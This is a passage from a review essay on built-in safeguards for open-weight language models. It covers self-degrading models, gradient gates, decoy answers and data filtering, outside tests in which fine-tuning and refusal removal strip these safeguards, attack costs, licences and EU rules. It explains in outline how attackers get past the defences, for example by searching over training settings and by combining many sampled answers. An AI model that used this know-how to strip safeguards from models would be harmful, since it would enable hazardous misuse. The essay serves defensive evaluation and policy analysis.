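| 0.0002 | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The strongest attack left the SEAM model with a score close to guessing, and even the weaker attacks that damaged it produced almost nothing harmful. The unprotected model became very harmful and stayed capable. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10 and its ability above 30. No attack in their main comparison compromised the SEAM model, but the mildest one in this table barely did, with a harmfulness of 11.7 and an ability of 49.7. That harmfulness is still low, but the result suggests that a gentle attack is more dangerous to this defence than a strong one.

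Wang and colleagues also tried attackers who mixed harmful and benign training data. When a fifth of the data was harmful, the unprotected model's harmfulness reached 76.6, compared with 9.5 for the SEAM model. The SEAM model kept its general ability, so it resisted the attack without self-destructing. They leave open what happens when an attacker deliberately pursues one harmful task while preserving the model's other abilities, as a competent attacker probably would.

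*SDD* (Self-Degraded Defense), by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), offers a simpler way to make a self-degrading model, using ordinary fine-tuning with no additional gradient calculations. It trains the model to respond to harmful requests with fluent answers about something else. For example, the model might answer a request for help with bullying a child with a short biography of J.K. Rowling. The researchers paired 8,000 harmful requests, covering 14 categories, with good answers picked at random from ordinary training sets. They used a second model to compare each request with its answer, and replaced any answer that was too close in meaning, in case it was useful.

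Probabilities add up to 1, so making a harmful answer more likely makes the model's previous answer less likely. A normal model would have refused, and it can lose that refusal while keeping its other abilities. An SDD model would have answered with good general writing, so harmful fine-tuning pushes it away from writing well. Chen and colleagues support this with a theorem, but it shows only that harmful training can reduce general ability under certain conditions. Making the Rowling biography less likely in reply to one request may or may not make the model worse at producing it in reply to others, depending on how much the two cases share inside the model. The case for SDD therefore rests on the experiments.

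After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the unprotected Llama 2 chat model gave answers with the highest harm rating 80% of the time, while the SDD version gave none. The harmful training also cut the SDD version's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 47.0% to 29.3%, removing about four-fifths of its advantage over guessing. Fine-tuning it on ordinary conversations instead raised the score to 49.1%. The protection was weaker on the version of Llama 2 without chat training, where 18.1% of answers received the highest harm rating after the attack, compared with 43.3% without SDD.

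The rate counts only answers given the highest harm rating, so some answers may still be harmful when it is 0%. Before any attack, the SDD chat model's average harm score was 2.14 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.06 for the unprotected model. This is probably because the judge scored irrelevant answers as worse than plain refusals. Irrelevant answers are also strange for users, so Chen and colleagues built a version that refuses before giving the irrelevant answer. They found that it resisted attacks about equally well.

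### Stopping the gradient

In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to keep harmful gradients from reaching the model. Training software computes gradients backwards, from the answer through the last layer to the first, so a block placed after the last layer would keep every layer from learning from the blocked example. They call their block a Unidirectional Safety Gate because activations can pass forwards through it but harmful gradients can't pass back.

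To recognise a harmful example, the developer runs a set of them through the model and records the activations at the place where the gate will go. These activations leave some directions almost unused. A matrix W keeps only the part of an activation that lies in the unused directions, and the gate measures how large that part is:

r(h) = ‖hW‖ / ‖h‖

where h is the activation and the double bars mean length. Suppose activations have two dimensions and every harmful one lies along the first. W then keeps only the second number. For a harmful activation of (2, 0), nothing is left and r is 0. For a safe activation of (1, 1), what is left is (0, 1), so r is about 0.71. The gate discards the gradient if r is at or below a threshold and lets it through otherwise.

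Huang and colleagues originally derive the blocking from a layer that multiplies each activation by a number close to zero for harmful examples, which makes the gradient vanish. A second component then undoes the multiplication so that the model's answers don't change. But if it undoes the multiplication exactly, it restores the gradient too. Their experiments use the explicit threshold rule instead.

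Tests of the gate used Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, with harmful examples from three datasets. Without the gate, fine-tuning Llama on one of these datasets raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 1% to 74%. With the gate, the share stayed at 1%, and it did not change for the other five combinations of model and dataset either.

This result is less impressive than it looks because Huang and colleagues set the threshold high enough to block every harmful example in the developer's collection, and the attacker's training data came from that collection. If the gate blocks every example, the layers before it don't change, so the model's score can't change either. It is more informative that harmful examples left out when building W also tended to have a lower r than safe ones, although the two groups overlapped. On the hardest dataset, blocking all the harmful examples also blocked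 21% of the safe ones for Qwen and 31% for Llama. When a few unfamiliar harmful examples got through, the gate usually kept working after small changes to the weights but could fail after large ones.

The bigger difficulty is that the gate has to stay in place. Huang and colleagues assume a "partially protected" release, in which the attacker can retrain most of the weights but can't remove or replace the gate. They suggest encrypting the gate or merging it with neighbouring calculations, but haven't validated such a release. An ordinary open-weight release has no such protection. The method may be better suited to a company that runs hosted fine-tuning, because its customers can't access the gate.

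### Giving a stripped model false answers

An attacker can remove a model's refusals without training it on harmful examples, so a defence triggered by harmful gradients would not activate. Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, assumes that the attacker will succeed and tries to make the resulting model useless as a source of hazardous information. The protected model refuses hazardous requests as usual. If someone removes its refusals, it answers those requests fluently but gets something important wrong.

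To make the false answers, or decoys, Russinovich removes the safeguards from a private copy of the model and collects its answers to questions about chemical and biological hazards. He then has the copy rewrite each answer, changing one critical element, such as a quantity, a temperature or the order of the steps. The rest, including the tone and level of detail, should stay the same so that nothing reveals that the answer is false.

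The model then has to learn to produce decoys only when someone has stripped it. During training, the software simulates refusal removal and rewards the decoys in that state. In the normal state, it trains the same weights to refuse hazardous requests and to stay close to the original model on harmless ones:

L = L_decoy (stripped state) + L_refuse (normal state) + 2 · L_unchanged (normal state)

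After 300 steps of this training, the stripped model still gives many usable answers. Russinovich samples 16 answers to each training question, has another AI model judge them, and trains the model to prefer the flawed ones. He repeats this for up to eight rounds.

Russinovich tested the trigger with a harmless behavior, training Qwen3 14B to print a marker phrase in response to certain prompts. When he trained it under simulated refusal removal, the phrase appeared in 0.55% of the intact model's answers and 99.98% of the stripped model's. When he trained it in the ordinary way, the phrase appeared in 78.31% of the intact model's answers and 0.14% of the stripped model's. So a developer can make a behavior depend on the collapse of the refusal direction, the same change that Hurtado's scan measures from outside.

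The table gives the share of hazardous answers after refusal removal that the AI judge rated fatally flawed, meaning the procedure would fail as written and a layperson wouldn't know why.

| Model | Stripped, no defence | Stripped, with Fool's Gold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 14% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 13% | 51% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 10% | 51% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 7% | 65% |
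| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2% | 86% |
| Qwen3 14B | 19% | 90% |

The smallest Qwen3.5 model failed the 40% standard Russinovich had set in advance, and the other seven passed. The gpt-oss figure is high partly because nearly half of that model's answers were flawed even without any defence.

Russinovich argues that even if half of a model's answers are correct, an attacker can't tell which half, and testing a chemical procedure is slow and expensive. This argument holds much better for some models than for others. Combining 64 answers to the same question recovered a fully usable procedure for 2 of 24 questions with Qwen3 14B, 6 with Gemma and 15 with Qwen3.5 27B. With Qwen3.5 27B, a patient attacker would mostly just need some extra computing time to get around the defence.

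Further training didn't remove the decoys when the attacker lacked correct answers. Russinovich retrained the protected Qwen3 14B with rewards for complying with requests, and 53% to 63% of its answers to new questions were still fatally flawed, compared with about 8% for an unprotected model. The reward couldn't correct these flaws because a convincing decoy looks like full compliance. The defence isn't designed to stop an attacker who already has verified answers to train on, though such an attacker also has less need of the model.

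Fool's Gold works only for a model's first release. If the developer has ever published the undefended version, an attacker can use that one, so the method can't protect the Llama and Qwen models already in circulation. It also doesn't stop prompts that trick the intact model into answering. A decoy procedure that fails can still be dangerous, since a wrong quantity or temperature can injure the person following it or their neighbours. Russinovich accepts that safe deployment would need closer supervision of the decoys' content than he has established.

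### Leaving the knowledge out

All these methods start with a model that has already learned dangerous material and try to control what happens when someone extracts it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed the material from the training data. They trained models from scratch, with and without text about biology that could help someone make a weapon, and compared the results.

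The filter has two stages, because running even a small AI model over hundreds of millions of documents takes a lot of computing. First, a simple program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which Llama 3.3 70B compiled from about 24,000 relevant papers. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training set. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those it classifies as dangerous. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document that the blocklist catches, about 8% of the main training set. This version removes a lot of harmless biology but misses fewer dangerous documents.

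The models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues tested their knowledge with the same biology questions that Tamirisa and colleagues used, but found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. So they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and added a version in which the model doesn't see the options together. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics but performed as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects, whereas TAR had made models less capable.

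The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of papers covering the knowledge they lacked. That is over ten times as much training as the post-training safeguards in the comparison could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of those safeguards.

This is still a small attack. It took 17 hours on two data-centre chips, or about $100 at $3 per chip-hour, and used only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. The experiment shows that $100 isn't enough for the attack to succeed, but it doesn't show how much would be.

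Filtering is the only approach here that doesn't react to a signature, whether harmful gradients or a missing refusal. If someone trains a filtered model on virology papers, the gradients are normal and the model learns as usual. It resists only because it has so much to learn. This gives filtering an advantage over a trap, because it has no trigger for an attacker to avoid. Removing the model's refusals also gains an attacker little, because the model has no hidden knowledge to reveal. And an honest laboratory can teach the model some virology without destroying it by accident.

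The weakness of filtering is that a model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. An attacker could supply similar information by connecting the model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could also read it without the model, so the extra help may be small. That argument is weaker for more capable models, which can combine many papers and explain how to apply them.

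Circuit breaking, another safeguard, covers part of this gap. It trains a model to divert its activations when it processes dangerous text, so that it can't use what it reads. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering from the summaries, but when O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with summaries in the prompt, none of the defences worked.

They also tried adding AI-written papers containing incorrect biology to the late stage of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and often increased the model's score on the dangerous topics. They suspect that the false papers made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess well, and that papers written one at a time didn't teach it a coherent false belief. Russinovich's decoys avoid this problem by falsifying the model's own answers instead of its training data, but the true knowledge stays in the weights.

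It isn't clear how well filtering works outside biology. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that it works best for whole fields of science and engineering, and poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to answer harmful requests. One attempt to filter the training data of gpt-oss was ineffective, and developers rarely publish enough detail to explain such differences. Larger models may also need stricter filters, because they learn more from the few documents that filters miss. Cybersecurity is particularly hard, since a model that has never read about attacks would be of little use to defenders.

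## Do built-in defences hold when the attacker controls the training?

Built-in defences mostly fail when the attacker controls the training. Outside researchers have retrained protected models to give harmful answers, often within a few hundred steps, and have defeated some defences without any training. The defences do stop some weak attempts, and restoring knowledge a model lacks seems harder than removing its refusals.

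### One defence against many attempts

A developer builds the defence before release and can't improve it in copies people have already downloaded. The attacker then chooses the training method, data and settings, often after reading a paper that explains how the defence works. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that there are few ways to defend an open-weight model and many ways to compromise one.

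A failed attempt costs the attacker very little. If harmful training ruins a self-degrading model such as SEAM, it ruins only the working copy, and the attacker can reload the original file and try other settings. Only one attempt has to work. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a defence stops 80% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries five times has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tries 20 times has a 99% chance. Real attempts aren't independent. Several may fail for the same reason, but an attacker can also learn from each failure.

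The attacker can usually tell when an attempt has worked by asking the model a few harmful questions. But Russinovich's decoys, the false answers that a stripped model gives, make success hard to recognise.

An attacker can also switch to another model, so protecting one model makes misuse harder only until an unprotected model becomes the better choice. A defence helps most on a model that is clearly more capable than every unprotected one. It helps little if the developer's previous release is nearly as good and has no such defence.

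### What happened when outsiders repeated the attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found early evidence that these defences were fragile by repeating the inventors' own tests. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* examined TAR and RepNoise, which trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful material into noise. The original RepNoise test always showed the model the attacker's examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the settings, the most successful run made the protected model about as harmful as the unprotected one.

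They also repeated three of the attacks from the TAR paper, five times each. That paper had reported that two of them failed completely and that the third raised the model's score on hazardous biology questions to about 45%, where guessing scores 25%. In the repeats, the best run of each attack scored over 60%, close to the model's score before it was protected. The original results fell within the range of the repeats, so they were sound as single runs, but they couldn't show what an attacker would achieve by trying again.

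Qi and colleagues compare a good safety claim to the rating on a safe. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A claim about a model could similarly specify the attacks, data and computing budget that the model withstood. But someone training a model at home can continue for weeks without a burglar's growing risk of being caught.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports later attacks on a wider set of existing defences, at up to five learning rates. Each attack stopped once the model scored over 60% on the hazardous biology questions. Every defence failed at one or more rates. TAR held for 510 steps at one rate but failed within about 130 at each of the other four.

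Rosati and colleagues also built a defence, SpecDef, and proved a limit on how much it can achieve. Training has to take smaller steps where the loss curves sharply, or it overshoots and ruins the model. SpecDef greatly increases this curvature by enlarging certain values in the weights, and compensates elsewhere so the model's answers stay the same. At a strong enough setting, ordinary fine-tuning broke the model within about ten steps.

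An attacker who understands the method can reverse it. If the defender raises the largest of these values to M, the attacker can reduce it to

M^(1/k)

by making the model at most about k times as large. For M = 10,000, doubling the model's size reduces the value to 100, and quadrupling it reduces the value to 10. If the defender squares M to 100 million, the attacker needs a model only twice as large as before to get the same result. The attacker's cost therefore grows much more slowly than the strength of the defence. Under the paper's assumptions, the same limit applies to a broad class of defences that work by slowing training down.

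### Testing many models in the same way

Researchers who propose defences use different attacks and measures of harm, which makes their results hard to compare. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights against the same nine attacks. Six attacks fine-tuned the model on harmful data, two fine-tuned it on harmless data, and one manipulated its internal states without changing its weights. For each combination of model and attack, the software tried 40 sets of training settings.

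Hossain and colleagues scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. They reported the most harmful version that had lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The limit matters because a badly damaged model can comply with every request and still be useless. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3 8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

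All 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack, including five versions of Llama 3 8B that their developers had released with built-in defences. One of these, TAR, reduced the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro score was only about 0.18 even before any attack, compared with 0.45 for ordinary Llama.

The researchers themselves then added seven defences to each of three models. Without a defence, the chat version of Llama 3 8B averaged 0.85 for harmfulness across the malicious attacks. TAR lowered this to 0.79 but had no effect on the other two models. With four of the defences, including the self-degrading SDD, average harmfulness stayed within 0.04 of the undefended result on both Llama chat and Qwen. The remaining two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced Llama's MMLU-Pro score to under 0.10 and still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or more.

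SDD's result is particularly informative because the SDD paper reported that harmful training wrecks the protected model's general ability. The 10% limit excludes wrecked models, so the search must have found settings that made the SDD model harmful without much of that damage. An attacker who checks general ability after each attempt would look for the same settings.

These are mostly small models, but the few tests on larger ones give no reason to expect them to resist harmful fine-tuning better. One kind of harmful fine-tuning took the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Neither model had an added defence.

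### When the attacker doesn't train

SEAM and TAR both defend a model against harmful fine-tuning, but refusal removal computes no harmful gradients, so it never triggers a trap like SEAM's. Some attackers leave the weights unchanged and get harmful answers by changing how they run the model.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with three sets of harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that received a harmful answer before and after refusal removal.

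| Requests | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM's general ability hardly changed. Its MMLU score went from 63.0% to 61.5%, so the model didn't self-destruct.

The figures after refusal removal favour the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues made up to 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version answered it harmfully. With a single version chosen in advance, SEAM gave harmful answers to 58% of the BeaverTails requests and 84% of the AdvBench ones, but 8% of the HarmBench ones. Ten chosen versions recovered about 85% of the full effect on average, which suggests that a modest search is enough.

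TAR's advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. A later comparison in the same paper gives 83% instead of 26% for TAR on BeaverTails after refusal removal, perhaps because the researchers trained the defended model differently. A separate analysis gives 77% instead of 33% on HarmBench.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports a similar weakness in three other models. One was a small Llama with a self-destructive safeguard, and another had received its safety training during pretraining. Attacks that involved no training substantially increased harmful answers.

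Kuo and colleagues propose a partial remedy called abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. During training, the software simulates refusal removal, measures how easily the edited model produces harmful answers, and adjusts the original weights to make those answers less likely. A developer can use ART alone or add it to another defence. These are the shares of BeaverTails requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered harmfully after each kind of attack:

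| Defence | After harmful fine-tuning | After refusal removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73% | 98% |
| TAR | 50% | 83% |
| ART | 77% | 65% |
| SEAM and ART | 74% | 78% |
| TAR and ART | 43% | 67% |

The attacker can choose either method, so the higher number in each row matters. By that measure, TAR and ART together reduce harmful answers from 99% to 67%, which is an improvement, but the model still answers most harmful requests. ART also prepares the model for the kind of edit it simulates, and newer tools edit models differently.

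### Are newer models harder to strip?

Model developers might be making refusals more durable even without special defences. The creator of one recent refusal-removal method reported that the usual older methods often fail on the latest models. Young (2026) checked this in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* by comparing five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release. He applied four methods to each model, or five in the smallest pair, with the same nominal search budget. An AI judge counted how many of 972 harmful requests each edited model refused.

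Whether the newer release refused more often than its predecessor depended on the model pair and the method. With the older methods, its refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher. With the newer method, it ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Young ran most combinations only once, and repeat runs on the smallest pair varied enough that many of these differences could be due to chance.

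But an attacker can choose the edit that works best on a given model, rather than an average one. The next table shows how often each model refused after that edit.

| Older → newer release | Older, after best edit | Newer, before any edit | Newer, after best edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B → Qwen3.8 27B | 4% | 90% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 27B → Gemma 4 31B | 27% | 89% | 1% |
| OLMo 2 32B → Olmo 3.1 32B | 4% | 84% | 11% |
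| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | 4% | 74% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen3.5 4B | 5% | 89% | 18% |

Three of the newer models kept somewhat more refusals than their predecessors, but all five lost most of their refusals. The higher figures may reflect the limited search more than the models' resistance. Young also tested eight stripped models published by others, and four of them refused less than his own best version of the same model. A public version of Qwen3.8 27B refused 1.4% of requests, compared with 14% for his, and one of Olmo 3.1 refused 0.7%, compared with 11%. Their average ability stayed within a percentage point of the original models'.

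### What it costs to undo a defence

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance in training steps. According to Casper and colleagues, papers proposing defences often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps or examples, but the best result in outside tests is several hundred steps. Qi and colleagues cite a claim that one defence, TAR, resists up to 5,000 steps, while Tamirisa and colleagues claim hundreds in their published abstract.

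The number of steps is also a poor measure of an attack's cost, because steps vary in how much text they process and take more computing on larger models. Even thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars, so Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether any amount of built-in resistance can be a meaningful barrier. They also consider it unclear whether finding suitable training data would hold attackers back more than the computing does.

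The Effective Altruism Forum essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the cost of the 10,000-step attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model at about $200. At the rental price used earlier, the cost is about $100. Both sums are small, but the model withstood the attack.

The cost of breaking a defence also falls after release, since computing gets cheaper and training methods improve. To keep the cost above a budget B for T years while it falls by a factor of r each year, a defence must cost at least

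B × rᵀ

to break today. The essay considers two rates. Better hardware alone gives r = 1.4, and adding improvements in training methods gives r = 4.2. Keeping the cost above $10,000 for three years would then require a defence that costs about $27,000 to break today at the slower rate and about $740,000 at the faster one. These are roughly 140 and 3,700 times the $200 estimate. The faster rate may exaggerate the problem, because it describes training a model from scratch, and fine-tuning might not improve as quickly.

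Larger models should cost more to attack, but nobody knows by how much. If cost rises in proportion to size, an attack that costs $200 on a model with 7 billion weights would cost $20,000 on one with 700 billion, which is below the $27,000 target and far below the $740,000 one. Cost would rise in proportion if larger models needed the same number of steps on the same data, but they may need fewer because they tend to learn more from each example.

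The price of training an equivalent model from scratch also limits how much protection any defence can add, because nobody would pay more than that to undo a safeguard. That price is falling. The essay's example is Evo 2, a biological model that cost an estimated $10 million to train. If prices fall at the faster rate, an equivalent would cost under $100,000 within about four years. Attackers also need less skill than before, because AI agents can now do much of the engineering that an attack requires.

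### Who might a weak defence still stop?

A defence can be useful even if it doesn't stop experts. Some evidence suggests it could deter people who would give up after one failed attempt, and could keep honest developers from weakening a model's safeguards by accident.

Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, and tuned two defences to resist it. One of them, Booster, reduced the harmfulness score of the attacked Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but reduced that of Llama 3 8B without chat training only from 0.56 to 0.41. The other, a variant of TAR, reduced the score of the chat version of Llama 3 8B from 0.39 to 0.22. Neither tuned defence held against the full-strength attack, where every score was at least 0.82.

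Defences may also help when fine-tuning weakens a model's safety by accident. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the chat version of Llama 3 8B had an average harmfulness of 0.35, compared with 0.26 for a version protected by CRL, an extension of circuit breaking. CRL made almost no difference against malicious attacks. Rosati and colleagues similarly distinguish between preventing accidental misuse, where slowing down training may be enough, and defending against a motivated attacker.

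Built-in defences are less effective against casual misusers than these results suggest, because casual misusers can usually download a copy from which someone else has removed the defence. A defence that takes a week to break delays everyone by a week, but only one person has to do the work. Its value therefore depends partly on whether model hubs restrict the first stripped copies before they spread.

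A stripped copy is less useful if the developer left the dangerous knowledge out, because someone must first teach it the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted this for 10,000 steps. But Rosati and colleagues trained a filtered model to score above 60% on the hazardous biology questions in about 126 steps at one learning rate. At a different learning rate, it reached only 48% after 510 steps.

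The two results conflict less than they appear to. O'Brien and colleagues had dropped the easily guessed questions. On the original questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The filtered model in Rosati and colleagues' test started at 41%, so some of its improvement may have come from better guessing. But guessing by length can't explain a score above 60%, and the test shows that 10,000 steps isn't a safe minimum.

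Filtering still did better than most alternatives in that test. At one learning rate, the filtered model took about 126 steps, TAR took 66 and an ordinary Llama took 10. The comparison isn't exact, because the filtered model was a different model with less training and might learn more slowly anyway. The result supports the claim that restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing refusals, though filtering's advantage over TAR was only about twofold.

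### What the defences do to honest users

A defence can make a model worse before anyone attacks it. Qi and colleagues found that the biosecurity version of TAR reduced Llama 3 8B's score on school mathematics problems from 74.4% to 4.8%, and on programming problems from 54.7% to 21.1%. When they asked the protected model 100 harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", it often replied with nonsense. Its compliance with unrelated harmful requests also rose, from 4.3% to 18.8% on one set, probably because the new training had weakened its existing refusals.

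In Kuo and colleagues' tests, SEAM lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score from 68.0% to 63.0%, while TAR lowered it to 47.4%. Both defended models also refused 2% to 3% of harmless requests, up from 0.1%. These side effects are larger than SEAM's inventors reported, but Kuo and colleagues used a newer Llama model and different training data.

Many people download an open-weight model to fine-tune it, so a defence that prevents fine-tuning removes much of the model's value. SpecDef hardly changes the released model's test scores, but it slows or breaks fine-tuning on any data, harmful or not. For example, it would hinder a hospital that wanted to fine-tune the model to write notes in its own format.

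Self-degrading models are supposed to avoid this problem, and Wang and colleagues aim for models that can still be adapted to harmless tasks. *CTRAP* (2025) describes a related method that makes a model lose its basic language ability under harmful fine-tuning, and reports that the method preserved performance on harmless tasks in Gemma 2, Llama 2 and Qwen2. SDD's inventors found that training on ordinary conversations did no harm. However, the inventors ran these tests themselves, and outside tests have mostly examined whether attacks succeed, not whether honest customers can still use the model.

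Ordinary conversations are also an easy test, since they look nothing like harmful training data. Legitimate tasks that use similar data are harder. A company building a hate-speech filter has to train on hate speech, and a security team may train on malicious code. If the gradients from this data are close enough to those of a harmful fine-tune, the model could deteriorate, and its users might spend weeks looking for a mistake in their own work. A better test would fine-tune a protected and an unprotected copy of the model on such data and compare how well each does the intended job.

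## What can licensors, regulators and police do with the evidence?

A signature can show that a file descends from a particular model and no longer refuses harmful requests. Removing those refusals from a language model usually breaks no law, and many licences allow it. EU duties for people who modify models apply only to modifications millions of times larger in scale. One exception is a UK law that will make it an offence to possess a model adapted to produce child sexual abuse images.

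### What a licence lets the developer do

A developer who publishes a model's weights also publishes a licence that sets the terms for using them. MIT and Apache 2.0, two common licences borrowed from ordinary software, let anyone use, change, republish and sell the model for any purpose if they keep the required notices. If someone removes the safety training from a model released on these terms, a comparison of the weights may prove it, but the developer cannot claim a breach, because the licence allows the change.

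Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified on April 1, 2026, are much stricter. They cover modified versions of Gemma models, except Gemma 4, which has a separate licence. Anyone who republishes a modified version must pass on the terms, mark the changed files and bind the next user to Google's list of prohibited uses. A 2024 copy of that list in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public collection of licence texts, includes "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters". If Google finds a breach, it can end the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy.

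An ancestry test and the model's responses to a few harmful requests could together support a claim that someone had removed a Gemma model's safeguards. But Gemma's terms also count a model as a derivative if its maker trained it on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly. An ancestry test would find nothing if that model started from unrelated weights.

The ban on circumventing filters is also open to dispute, because a filter is usually a separate program and someone who edited only the weights could say they hadn't circumvented one. The same clause bans intentionally driving Gemma to act against the policy. That fits refusal removal better, but Google would have to show what the person intended.

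Enforcing Google's Gemma terms is harder than proving a breach. Under the terms, anyone who uses the model agrees to them, wherever they got it, but someone who downloaded a compressed copy without the terms attached might say they never agreed. Disputes go to courts in Santa Clara County, California, which can do little about an anonymous uploader in another country. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise". It could restrict a Gemma model on Google Cloud, but it has no connection to a copy on a private computer.

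Google's most practical remedy is probably to ask a hub to remove the file. It wouldn't need to identify the uploader, and a licence breach is a clearer reason for removal than a general worry about misuse. As with other takedowns, existing copies would keep working.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, use Meta to show how weak these restrictions can be. Meta's licence explicitly prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its open-weight models for Chinese military purposes. Özcan and colleagues conclude that access to the weights matters more than legal restrictions on their use. That seems right for a foreign army, which has little to fear from an American licence, but it is less clear for an ordinary company, which has customers and assets to lose.

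### The security review in GLM-5.3's licence

Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 restricts large hosting companies but not people who remove the model's refusals. Z.ai reports in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability grew faster than expected as it scaled up the last stage of training. Z.ai therefore delayed releasing the weights, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and published them on August 25, 2026.

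According to *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian technology company noze, the model's licence follows the MIT licence almost word for word and expressly allows fine-tuning and derivatives. It adds one condition for companies that let customers run or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. If such a company and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months, it must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it.

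The condition doesn't apply to a company that builds the model into a specific feature of a product, or that only passes requests to a model hosted by someone else. It mainly affects the largest cloud companies. Those companies are well placed to see signatures when they run fine-tuning for customers, so Z.ai could use the review to make them screen fine-tuning jobs. But Z.ai could also use its discretion to delay a competitor.

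noze's account of the licence includes no ban on removing refusals, so the people who uploaded these modified versions of GLM-5.3 to Hugging Face seem to have complied with it, even if they broke Hugging Face's rules. Z.ai also released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the unmodified MIT licence. By September 2, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times.

The condition could affect Hugging Face, which will have an affiliate with revenue far above $10 billion if Nvidia completes its purchase of the company. Storing GLM-5.3 for download probably wouldn't require a review, but letting visitors run it on Hugging Face's machines might.

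| Licence | Does removing refusals break it? | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| MIT or Apache 2.0 | No | Report the file under the hub's own rules |
| GLM-5.3 | Apparently not | Withhold approval from a very large hosting company |
| Gemma terms | Probably | End the licence, ask for removal or sue |

### When a modifier becomes a provider under EU law

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider, but only if the modification is significant. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold for this, which is more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

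Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of weights unchanged, so the test mostly compares the amount of text used for fine-tuning with the amount used for the original training. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, at six operations per weight for each token. To exceed a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³ operations, someone would have to fine-tune the model on more than 5 trillion tokens.

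Refusal removal involves running the model rather than training it. Running it takes about two operations per weight for each token, and the table assumes 100,000 tokens per attempt.

| Change to the 8-billion-weight model | Operations | How far below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal removal, one attempt | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 150 million times |
| Fine-tuning on 1 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ | 5 million times |
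| Refusal removal, 1,000 attempts | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 150,000 times |
| Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 17,000 times |

The fine-tuning in the last row uses as much text as the longest attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, and it still falls far short. If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the guidelines instead use a third of a fixed threshold, which is 10²³ operations for most models. Fine-tuning on a million tokens would still fall short by a factor of about 700,000.

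Lowering the threshold wouldn't close this gap. A threshold low enough to cover people who remove a model's refusals would also cover almost everyone else, as would the cap on unrecorded computing that Gomes proposes. Anonymous uploaders would be the least likely to file the paperwork.

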